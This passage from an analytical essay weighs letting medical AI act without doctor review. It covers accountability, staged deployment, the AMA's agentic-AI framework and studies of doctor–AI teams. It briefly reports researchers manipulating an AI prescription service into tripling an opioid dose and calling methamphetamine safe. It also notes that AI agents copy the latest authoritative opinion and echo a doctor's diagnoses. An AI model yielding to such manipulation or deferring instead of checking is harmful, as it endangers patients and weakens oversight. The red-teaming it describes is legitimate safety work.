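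The surgeon Jonathan Slotkin reached a similar view after reading data that Waymo itself released on 100 million miles of driving. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he compared deaths on American roads to the loss of a plane with more than 100 people aboard every day, and said driverless cars might eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts a surgeon's essay, which counts more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year, with a forthcoming book that argues the opposite. One of the book's authors is disturbed by trials of autonomous vehicles because of the deaths and injuries they have already caused.

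The claim about deaths is hard to establish because deaths are rare per mile driven. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 39,000 deaths is a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about one death over the distance in Waymo's data set, which is too few to detect a 70% difference. Researchers would need data from far more miles, or would have to infer the effect on deaths from less serious crashes.

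If driverless cars clearly killed fewer people, few of us would insist on a human driver just so the police had someone to charge. But the comparison with cars can't show that medical AI is clearly safer than doctors. Waymo's record comes from real roads, while most of the evidence about medical AI comes from simulated cases. A crash is also obvious at once, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for years, so a hospital could use inferior software for a long time without knowing. And because Waymo runs its own cars, it is the natural party to question after a crash. A patient harmed by medical software may have to deal with its maker, a hospital and a doctor, each of whom can blame the others.

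Emanuel and Baker-Butler also write that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that the American Geriatrics Society lists as inappropriate for their age, such as certain sedatives and acid-reducing medicines. These figures are a good reason not to compare AI with a doctor who makes no mistakes, but they don't show how many of the errors AI would have avoided, and not every listed prescription injures the patient. Emanuel told Southwick that the rate of misdiagnosis is high but "we don't know exactly how high", and he wants better data for comparison.

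### Patients who have no doctor to see

Many patients can't get or afford a doctor's appointment. If one of them ran out of blood-pressure medicine, software that renewed his prescription could leave him better off even if it was less careful than a doctor. On this access argument, AI only has to be better than no care for these patients. Matthias's lung-cancer system was similarly designed for places with no expert to check each diagnosis.

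Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would soon make medical care essentially free and let doctors extend their knowledge and care to five or ten times as many people, according to Battelle (2025) in *Will AI Replace Doctors?*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does*, Emanuel warned that ignoring the evidence for AI "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health".

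The access argument is persuasive where there is no doctor, but it is not a reason for a hospital to remove a doctor it already employs. Khosla's forecast could also come true with AI assisting doctors, since a doctor who uses it to see ten times as many patients still makes decisions. The choice between AI and nothing is also partly political. A government that pays for software because a town has no clinic could have paid for a clinic instead, and cheap software may make it less likely to do so.

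Wachter worries about how AI-only care would be distributed. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, while care from AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class". *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026) presents him as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine. But if AI-only care spreads because it is cheap, poorer patients could receive it before anyone knows whether it is good enough.

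The *JAMA* paper argues that Wachter has the ranking backwards. If AI alone makes better decisions, a rich patient who pays a doctor to check them is paying for worse care. But if the paper's forecast is wrong about a task, the poor will suffer most of the errors, and they are also the least able to hire a lawyer or pay for a second opinion. A government could reduce this danger by requiring the same evidence before software acts alone in a poor district as in a rich one. It would also be reassuring if people who could afford any doctor chose the same software.

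### The argument about doormen

Wachter answered the essay in the post "On Straw Men and Doormen", and the reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler shows that the two sides agree on a good deal. In a passage they quote, Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform humans at diagnosis and management when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". In introducing their reply, he went further and agreed that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem.

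They still disagree about whether AI can do this now. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which laypeople who described cases to a chatbot got much worse diagnoses than the chatbot gave from written case summaries. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms. They cite other studies in which AI questioned patients or actors directly and did well.

TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* recounts Wachter's comparison of doctors with doormen. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work. But doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Wachter calls that mistaken expectation the doorman fallacy. An employer who defines a job by its most visible task may not notice the worker's other tasks until after dismissing him. Doctors also break bad news and help patients find the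 option that suits them, and Wachter expects patients to keep valuing this even as AI gets better at diagnosis. The luxury buildings fit his other prediction uncomfortably well, because they suggest that human attention may survive mainly for those who can pay.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy wonderful but reject it for medicine. A building loses little by keeping a doorman, but they think keeping a doctor in the loop will do more harm than good. They accept that doctors may contribute something beyond accuracy, but ask whether it would outweigh the accuracy patients lose.

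Their reply works against a doctor who can override the software. It has less force against one who stays to talk to the patient but leaves the dose alone, because her presence need not make the prescription worse. The oncologist Vinay Prasad goes further and doubts that the human contact has to come from a specialist. He guesses that conversations about the end of life take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and suggests that a nurse with a good bedside manner could have many of them. But some of what Wachter values can't be separated from the decision about treatment. If the software recommends surgery and a doctor helps Tomás see that he would rather live with his tumour, she has changed his treatment and in effect overridden the software.

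### Objections to the evidence and the authors' interests

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects to both the evidence and the authors' idea of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid, he points out that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some do not support the conclusion. He also cites a February 2026 study, apparently the Oxford one, in which most patients could not communicate effectively with the models. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. His answer is a fair defence of a prediction about 2030, but it gives hospitals no reason to remove reviewers in 2026.

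In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte told Axios that carrying out a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would probably say no today, but their answer might change if they learned that more patients survived with the AI. The case for letting AI act alone is about particular tasks, and it could hold for reading a test result even if medicine as a whole remains an art.

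In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, published by UCSF, the physician Sumant Ranji notes that many of the studies favouring AI measure processes of care, such as whether a doctor follows a guideline. Improving a process, he says, often fails to improve outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. He mentions a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI advice improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Better simulations would not solve this problem. It also applies to the figure for inappropriate prescriptions, which measures what doctors prescribed and not what happened to the patients.

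Emanuel accepts much of this. When the cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the superiority of AI "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine, Emanuel agreed that few were and that AI needs such testing. He told Southwick that missing rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding back real-world trials. That may be true, but hospitals could still learn a good deal by running AI on live cases without acting on its output, then comparing its decisions with the doctors' and with what later happened to the patients.

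Critics also point to the authors' financial interests. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary-care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with its own health-care companies, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, the UCSF doctor sees a "direct financial incentive" to promote autonomous AI and wonders whether a stronger conflict of interest is possible. Curai treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so it could probably cut its costs if the law let AI do more alone.

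Prasad answers that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, including doctors who consult for drug companies. He would like every such essay to appear beside a rebuttal by someone with no conflict of interest. His answer shows that the authors are not unusual, but not that readers should trust them. Emanuel's history counts somewhat in his favour. In the 2010s he dismissed Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and he began to reconsider only after reading Wachter's book. But he then recruited Khosla to help check the premise, and Khosla proposed adding his son. Authors' interests could influence how they select and interpret studies from a large body of research, just as doctors' interest in their own work could influence the AMA. Independent researchers should repeat the review before anyone changes the law because of it.

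### Who would answer for the software's mistakes

Emanuel told Southwick that autonomous AI will inevitably make mistakes, as doctors do. He listed "Who's going to be responsible" among the questions that society must settle before AI comes into wide use, but he did not answer it. The essay calls for urgent work on liability, and epocrates notes that current rules on regulation and liability are based on the assumption that a human supervises the AI.

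This is a serious omission because the moral argument depends on an answer. Patients would give up a doctor who answers for each decision in return for a lower risk of harm. That trade is much better for them if a hospital or company will explain any harm and pay compensation. Otherwise, the hospital and the company could keep the savings from removing the reviewer while injured patients bear the cost of the errors.

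A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, would make the company that supplies the AI the health-care provider in place of a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the version the institute posted in September 2026. A state would license the company, and its AI could diagnose and prescribe without human supervision of each case. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on the service for treatment. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

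The bill would give an injured patient an identifiable party to pursue, which the *JAMA* paper does not do. But its safeguards are weak. A new company would receive a provisional licence for two years, and if the state failed to decide within 90 days, the company would get the licence automatically on its own sworn statement. To move beyond the provisional stage, the AI would have to perform as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The argument from avoidable deaths requires more, because it justifies removing the reviewer only if the AI does better alone than with a doctor checking it.

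Defenders of autonomous AI can reply that compulsory review does not solve the accountability problem either. Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asked Wachter whether it is fair to make doctors the human in the loop once they have learned to trust software that is nearly always right. When the software fails, Wachter says in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the doctor is the one "holding the bag", which would make the doctor the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

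A hospital could avoid this by making its medical director answerable for the software as a whole, as in the renewal example, while the company paid compensation for faults in its product. Emanuel and his co-authors could accept this arrangement without weakening their case, because the director would never change an individual prescription, so could not introduce the errors they fear.

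## The case for starting with low-risk uses and widening AI's authority in stages

Even if a hospital's medical director accepted responsibility for every prescription renewal, the hospital would still have to decide when to let the software issue renewals on its own. Advocates of staged deployment propose starting AI on work where errors do little harm and are easy to see and reverse, then gradually extending its authority to riskier work only as evidence accumulates.

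Supporters of starting with low-risk uses argue that no one can yet answer well for AI's errors. When software harms a patient, its maker may not know how often it makes that kind of error, the hospital may have no procedure for investigating it, and the patient may not know whom to ask for compensation. These failings matter less when the errors are small. A patient whom software books into the wrong clinic loses an afternoon, and an apology and a new appointment remedy most of the harm. If software renews a prescription at a dose that stops a patient's heart, the harm cannot be undone, and the family may spend years finding out who should explain it.

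Like Parsons and Rodman, advocates of staging think that someone must be able to answer for a high-risk decision. But they think hospitals and AI makers can reduce the accountability problem as they gain experience. Like Emanuel, they expect AI to do some tasks alone, though they would not remove a human reviewer based on a forecast.

### What each stage should provide

Each stage should give the hospital something it needs for the next one, or it only causes delay. The most obvious benefit is a measured error rate. Matthias held that people deserve blame only for what they know about and control. A medical director who knows that the software gets two prescription renewals in 1,000 wrong, mostly for patients with failing kidneys, can't plead ignorance if she lets it handle those patients anyway. Measuring errors narrows the responsibility gap as well as making care safer. It also helps with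 compensation, because an insurer can set a price for covering a harm once it knows how often the harm occurs.

Staff also learn how the software fails. A pharmacist who has seen it overlook blood tests from outside laboratories knows which renewals to check, which she could not learn from an overall error rate. The hospital can also test its procedures for stopping the software and compensating patients. Staff must be able to switch it off at night, find everyone who received a faulty renewal, telephone them and arrange payment. If nobody on the night shift has the authority to do this, the hospital should find out while the software is only booking appointments.

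Good performance may not be enough to justify every move from one stage to the next. *Beyond the Exam* defends its ethical redlines by arguing that accurate results do not show whether a system can answer for a decision as a doctor does. Staging can meet part of this objection if each stage also tests accountability. The software would get no new authority until its maker and the hospital had explained its earlier errors and paid for the damage. But someone who thinks a person should judge every patient's case will want to rule out some stages permanently.

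### Staging by sector, by task and by supervision

"Start with low-risk uses" can mean three plans. Staging by sector means using AI in another industry, such as logistics, before using it in health care. Staging by task happens within health care, and typically runs from scheduling and supplies to documentation, then triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care), diagnosis and finally treatment. Staging by supervision means gradually reducing human oversight of a single task. The hospital starts with a silent trial, in which the software runs on live cases without affecting care. Next, a person approves every decision, then a person audits only a sample, and finally the software acts alone.

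The plans differ in how much changes from one step to the next. When a hospital stops approving every renewal and audits a sample instead, the software, patients and records stay the same, so most of what staff have learned still applies. Moving from scheduling to triage gives the software a new job and probably requires different software. When a company moves from handling parcels to working with patients, almost nothing carries over except general experience of managing AI. A company's claim to have used AI safely for years therefore means little unless the company says what the AI did and who checked it.

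A landscape report by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society gives some support for the usual order of tasks, in which AI is used for documentation before treatment. It found that successful uses of AI involved clearly bounded tasks and fitted into clinicians' existing work. The organisations using the systems had tested them in real conditions and could monitor them over time. AI did best at retrieving, classifying or summarising information, and was less reliable where a task needed clinical judgement under uncertainty. The order is only approximate, however, since diagnosing eye disease from a retinal photograph is a narrower task than triaging anyone who telephones.

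American health care has not widened AI's role in stages, starting with low-risk uses. AI is already used in nearly every part of the system, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview from the health-policy research organisation KFF. Surveys suggest that roughly half of doctors use OpenEvidence, a free tool that supports clinical decisions, and that 27% of adults have used AI for questions about their physical health. Insurers, doctors and hospitals adopted AI without much federal intervention, so no regulator required them to begin with low-risk uses such as scheduling.

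### Route planning compared with a treatment decision

Two AI systems at the delivery company DHL show why logistics looks like a good place to begin. Gina Chung, who ran innovation for DHL in the Americas, described them in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The First Day Is the Worst Day*, an interview from about 2020.

One DHL system plans routes for vans that deliver and collect parcels. Requests come in throughout the day, so the software keeps recalculating the best route and sending it to the driver's phone or tablet. Drivers can ignore the recommendation, and some who have covered the same streets for years know a better way. When one of them departs from the route, DHL tries to find out why and uses the answer to improve its recommendations for new drivers, who lack that knowledge.

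The other system uses a camera and image-recognition software to inspect pallets on their way to an aircraft. It looks for dents and other signs that a pallet cannot safely support another on top. When the software flags a pallet, a worker takes it out and labels it. Workers who think the software is wrong can mark the error, and DHL checks whether the algorithm needs improvement. Chung said accuracy looked low when a pilot project began and rose drastically over the following weeks. She gave no figures and was describing her own programme, so the interview is better evidence of how DHL organised the work than of how well the software performed.

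Planning a delivery route is much less risky than making a treatment decision on every criterion of high risk. A bad route makes parcels late, but the driver may see the mistake at the next junction and turn round, and DHL can refund the customer. A bad renewal of an ACE inhibitor can kill the patient before anyone notices it.

Visible errors are also easier to correct. DHL can compare a driver's route with the software's on the same day and correct the software many times before anyone suffers much. A doctor may never find out which renewals were wrong, because patients who get worse may go to another hospital or appear to die of their original illness. Chung often says that "the first day for AI is the worst day". A delivery company can tolerate that, but in medicine the first patients would suffer the worst errors. A hospital therefore has a much stronger reason to begin with a silent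 trial.

DHL's drivers and warehouse workers could also refuse any of the AI's recommendations. Their experience is with AI that assists people, so it would not justify letting AI act alone, even in logistics.

### When logistics is dangerous

Logistics can be high-risk in a hospital. Suppose a hospital lets software manage its drug stocks, and after three years without problems the software cuts the supply of a rarely used antidote to a few doses. The hospital saves money every month, and nobody notices anything wrong. Then several poisoned patients arrive on the same night, and one dies while staff phone other hospitals for more. The error is grave, irreversible and hidden until it is too late. Route planning would also become high-risk if a van were carrying blood for an urgent transfusion.

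Billing failures can also affect patients. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a large billing and technology firm, with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) reports that the attack disrupted payments and care nationwide and affected about 193 million people. AI did not cause the attack, but the disruption shows why we should not assume that administrative software can fail harmlessly.

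Some treatment decisions carry little risk. An emergency doctor writing in the Los Angeles Times (*AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first*, 2026) would let AI refill birth control and treat cold sores and yeast infections, and notes that many parts of the world provide such care without a prescription. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, so the software would have to ask the right questions. Even so, letting AI treat a cold sore is probably safer than letting it manage the stock of antidotes.

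Deciding where AI should start is therefore better done use by use than sector by sector. The Progressive's essay similarly holds that different uses need separate analyses of risk and benefit. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* recommends governance in proportion to a system's intended use and potential harm, and the European Union's AI Act also assigns risk classes mainly by intended use. Each use has to be described narrowly enough to separate ordering antidotes, for example, from ordering paper towels.

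Decisions to widen an AI's authority should take account of where it is used. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that medical AI's performance depends heavily on how a hospital implements it, so the same product can give very different results at another hospital.

### Opening and closing the gates

Before reducing supervision of software that handles prescription renewals, a hospital could run a silent trial, in which doctors handle every request as usual while the software records what it would have done. The hospital should hide the doctor's decision from the software, because AI agents tend to adopt the latest authoritative opinion they receive, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. An agent that copied the doctor would look more accurate than it was. Independent doctors would then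 judge the cases in which the software and the doctor disagreed, and a sample of the rest, without knowing which decision was the software's.

The hospital should put the software into live use if it makes serious errors no more often than the hospital's doctors do, both overall and among patients with poor kidney function, and if outsiders cannot manipulate it. According to the Los Angeles Times essay, researchers in March 2026 got an AI prescription service to triple an opioid dose and to label methamphetamine as safe. A trial with honest patients would not reveal such a weakness, so the hospital should also employ people to attack the system.

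Once the software is live, a doctor approves every renewal, and the hospital can measure what her review adds. A second group of doctors can recheck a sample afterwards to estimate how many of the software's errors she catches and how many correct decisions she wrongly overrules. If her review prevents more harm than it causes, the hospital should not move on to sample audits. If it doesn't, the hospital has good reason to use her time elsewhere. If a renewal causes a death or serious injury, the software should go back to a silent trial until the hospital understands the cause.

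A sample audit saves work but finds problems slowly. Suppose the software gets one renewal in 1,000 wrong and a doctor checks one in 20 at random. Even if she recognises every error she sees, the software will on average have issued 20,000 renewals, 20 of them wrong, by the time she finds one. She could find errors sooner by checking every patient with an abnormal blood test and a small sample of the others.

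The hospital should end routine audits only if patients' outcomes, such as emergency admissions for high potassium, have stayed at least as good as they were under doctors, and for long enough to rule out luck. It should keep counting those admissions afterwards and bring the doctors back at once if it finds a cluster. Some harm will appear late. A proposed resolution that the AMA (2026) received in April called for regular meetings to review every patient whose care involved AI recommendations, including any delayed consequences. Discussing every patient would be impractical when a system handles thousands of renewals, but a hospital could discuss every emergency admission among those patients.

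Some events should reduce the software's authority even if no one has been harmed. A new version of the model may behave differently, and so may the old version after the hospital changes its laboratory system. After either change, a doctor should approve every renewal until a new audit shows that the software still works as well as before. It also matters when the software does something that startles staff. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats such "automation surprise" as a sign that the designers planned the oversight for a less autonomous system than the one they had.

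AI can also be given authority over only part of a task. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, an internal-medicine consultant in Gurgaon, India, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within targets and limits that clinicians set, and it may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. A hospital could likewise begin by letting software renew only unchanged doses for patients with recent, normal blood tests. If it later wanted the software to start patients on new medicines, good results with renewals would justify only a new silent trial.

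Cohen points out that evaluating and monitoring AI is expensive and some hospitals can't afford it. They could share the results of silent trials, but each would still need to run a smaller check on its own cases.

### The AMA framework and graded autonomy

The AMA adopted the central idea of staging on 13 October 2026, when it released a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Agentic AI can carry out a task of several steps by itself, and Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that an error could therefore cause significant harm before a clinician can step in. Kallur's summary for the National Law Review quotes the framework's principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework has four questions:

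1. What clinical function does the AI perform? The answer should cover the task, the patients and the setting.
2. What is the evidence that it can do this, and what would follow from a failure? The worse the consequences, the more rigorous the review should be.
3. What may the AI do, and under what conditions? Providers should define its permitted actions and the oversight it needs.
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? Providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

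The AMA recommends frequently reassessing the evidence and the AI's authority, so that the authority can shrink as well as grow. Its accountability rule is close to Matthias's principle, and would protect a doctor who had only seconds to check each renewal from taking all the blame. But KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* explains that the framework sets no requirements for doctors or developers. A hospital must therefore still decide how much evidence is enough. The AMA says the questions will guide its own work on liability, licensing and regulation.

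The framework is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's June 2026 policy that AI should not be an autonomous decision-maker. If that policy still stands, AI could not gain the authority to act alone, however strong the evidence. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the association opposes AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. State medical boards may settle on a position between the framework and this stricter view. KFF reports that an FSMB workgroup met in early October to begin writing recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision.

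Gupta calls for "graded autonomy" in India. He would automate low-risk administration first and expand AI's clinical tasks only after testing and audit on Indian patients, because a system that works elsewhere may not suit them. He cites a 2026 study in *Nature* that tested an autonomous system called MIRA on 311 cases with simulated health records. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for doctors. Gupta thinks this proves the system is capable, but not that it is ready for use. He also shares Wachter's worry about AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor.

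### Patients harmed by waiting

Every stage takes time, and some patients will suffer in the meantime. The emergency doctor in the Los Angeles Times, who has joined a company that provides care with AI, argues that most Americans who turn to AI are choosing between AI and nothing. The essay says that only 1% of patients with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs and that more than half die within five years. These figures don't show how many of these patients AI would treat correctly, but they make it hard to regard waiting under the present system as safe.

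Whether a delay harms patients depends on whether the software is better. Suppose again that 15 in every 100,000 patients die with a doctor's review and 10 without it, and that a million patients a year need the decision. A six-month delay then results in 25 more deaths. If the software would have caused 20 deaths per 100,000 instead, the same delay prevents 25 deaths. The hospital can't know which case it is in until it has tested the software, so an early trial is very valuable and a long delay after good results is hard to defend.

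AI's authority should therefore widen faster in some uses than in others. Software for cold sores needs less evidence than software for heart failure, and where patients have no doctor, it is fair to compare software with what they would otherwise do. Software can still fail that comparison. The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. A patient with chest pain who is falsely reassured by a chatbot may be worse off than one who gets no advice and goes to hospital.

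### Pilots that become permanent

A hospital may also widen AI's authority without deciding to. Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) describe in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* how police in Delhi first used face recognition to identify missing children, then used it for general policing without rigorous safeguards against misidentification. The software counted a score of 80% as a match. If it wrongly matches a missing child, the family will probably notice when they see the child, but a wrong match with a suspect could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. A hospital could just as easily extend its prescription-renewal software from blood-pressure pills to opioids because the software was already in place.

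A pilot usually continues unless somebody admits a problem and finds another way to do the work. Hospitals and regulators could reverse this default by giving each grant of authority an expiry date. The software would then lose its authority unless a named person reviewed the results, published them and signed a renewal for a specified use. Utah's prescription pilot with the company Doctronic, which a resolution before the AMA mentions, could follow the same rule.

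An expiry date on software's permission to renew prescriptions is credible only if the hospital can manage without the software. If the doctors who used to handle renewals have been dismissed or have lost the skill, switching it off could leave thousands of patients without medicine. The hospital would have to keep enough trained staff to take the work back, which would use up some of the savings. If it is unwilling to pay for them, it should demand much stronger evidence before letting the software act alone, because it could not practically reverse the decision.

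## Does adding a doctor to AI improve the decision?

A hospital that keeps enough doctors to take prescription renewals back from the software still has to decide whether they should check its work while it is in use. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that checking would make care worse. Whether they are right depends on how often doctors correct the software's mistakes and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones. Researchers have measured both for several kinds of diagnosis, though seldom with real patients.

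### How good a reviewer has to be

In the renewal example, review helped only if the doctor removed more errors than she added. To express the same test in terms of accuracy, let *a* be the probability that the software is right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. The accuracy of the pair is:

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

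This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), meaning the ratio of her correction rate to her spoiling rate must exceed the ratio of the software's right answers to its wrong ones.

If the software is right 80% of the time, it gives four correct answers for every wrong one. A doctor who wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers must then correct more than 20% of the errors to improve on the software. If it is right 90% of the time, the ratio is nine to one and she must correct more than 45%. Once the software is right more than about 95.2% of the time, she would lower its accuracy even if she corrected every error, unless she overrode fewer correct answers.

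The formula counts a fatal dose and a needless blood test as one error each. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and the doctor corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 decisions, she removes 30 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. Her review still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those she adds. In general, review reduces total harm when *c*/*w* is greater than *h* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *h* is the average harm of an error she adds divided by the average harm of an error she removes.

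With prescription renewals, this weighting could favour either the AI alone or the AI with a doctor. Stopping a dangerous dose justifies a small loss of accuracy if the doctor's mistakes only send some patients for an extra blood test, but not if they leave patients with heart failure without their medicine.

### Seven studies of doctors who could overrule the AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent condition and applies it to seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and gave a final decision. The paper counts how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred, which is enough to calculate *a*, *c* and *w*. In the table, "corrections needed" is the share of AI errors the doctors needed to correct to match the AI's accuracy, given how often they overrode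 its correct answers.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Correct AI answers overridden | AI errors corrected | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 20% | 66% | 81% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 16% | 49% | 82% |
| Inflamed small bowel on endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 39% | 42% |
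| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 11% | 86% | 39% |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 10% | 63% | 41% |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 5% | 42% | 15% |

Doctors with AI did better than doctors alone in all seven studies, but better than AI alone in only three. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI alone, because they rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions corrected far fewer errors but rarely overrode a correct answer, and they improved on the AI by seven points.

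In all four studies where review lowered accuracy, the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". The pattern fits Emanuel's rule, but five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. In the two that used a real one, doctors improved on the AI. Doctors may find a real AI's errors easier to recognise, which would be worth testing, but two studies are too few to show it.

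### What the pooled studies found

The pooled evidence contradicts the general rule that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a short statement in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites this rule as the "fundamental theorem of informatics".

The 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which the *JAMA* essay draws on, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much the result depended on which was stronger. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

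That meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released an update in *AutoAnalysis* that was limited to generative AI and included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. However, only 171 of the comparisons included AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers describe their own checks of this work as small. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average doesn't reliably predict the result for any particular hospital task.

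Both analyses also set a demanding standard by comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone. When the person and the AI have similar scores, chance partly decides which comes out ahead, so this comparison makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers in the earlier meta-analysis and argues that the pessimistic result arose because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. Someone who uses an AI system for an hour has little chance to find out where it fails, whereas a pharmacist who has worked with it for a year may know which renewals to check. This is a reason for hospitals to tell reviewers how their overrides turned out.

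A separate analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies from health care. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to the Hindustan Times, but fewer than half of the teams beat both partners and some did worse. Medical Economics quotes its conclusion that the teams did not outperform AI alone. But a team that does not outperform the AI may still match it, and the argument from avoidable deaths applies only where adding a doctor makes the results worse. If the doctor and the AI together are about as accurate as the AI alone, her review adds time and expense but not deaths, and a hospital could reasonably keep her so that someone who considered the case can answer for the decision.

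Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using large language models did not always outperform the models alone in studies that tested both. Clinicians also wrote better documentation with the models, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

The results also depend on how the doctor and the AI work together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a Stanford-led study published in 2026 by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion to 27 of them before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw the AI's opinion. In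 both groups the AI could summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

Doctors without AI scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either group that saw its opinion. But this figure came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The order mattered for the final diagnosis and next steps, where doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher.

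When the AI answered second, it tended to repeat the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. An AI that sees the doctor's opinion is therefore a weaker check on it. The AI may likewise have swayed the doctors who went second, since Everett and colleagues suspect that AI advice is more persuasive before a doctor has made up her mind. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the doctor and the AI answer separately before their answers are compared.

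An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases but an ordinary chatbot, and doctors with access to the chatbot did not score significantly better than doctors without it. The customised version probably explains much of the improvement. But the doctors in the earlier trial also had less experience with generative AI; 32% had never used it, compared with 8% in the later trial.

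Other studies also favour having doctors use the AI's answer while they are still thinking. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports an analysis by Liu and colleagues in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked with it in sequence. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who used AI during their reasoning did about as well as those who used it afterwards, and sometimes better.

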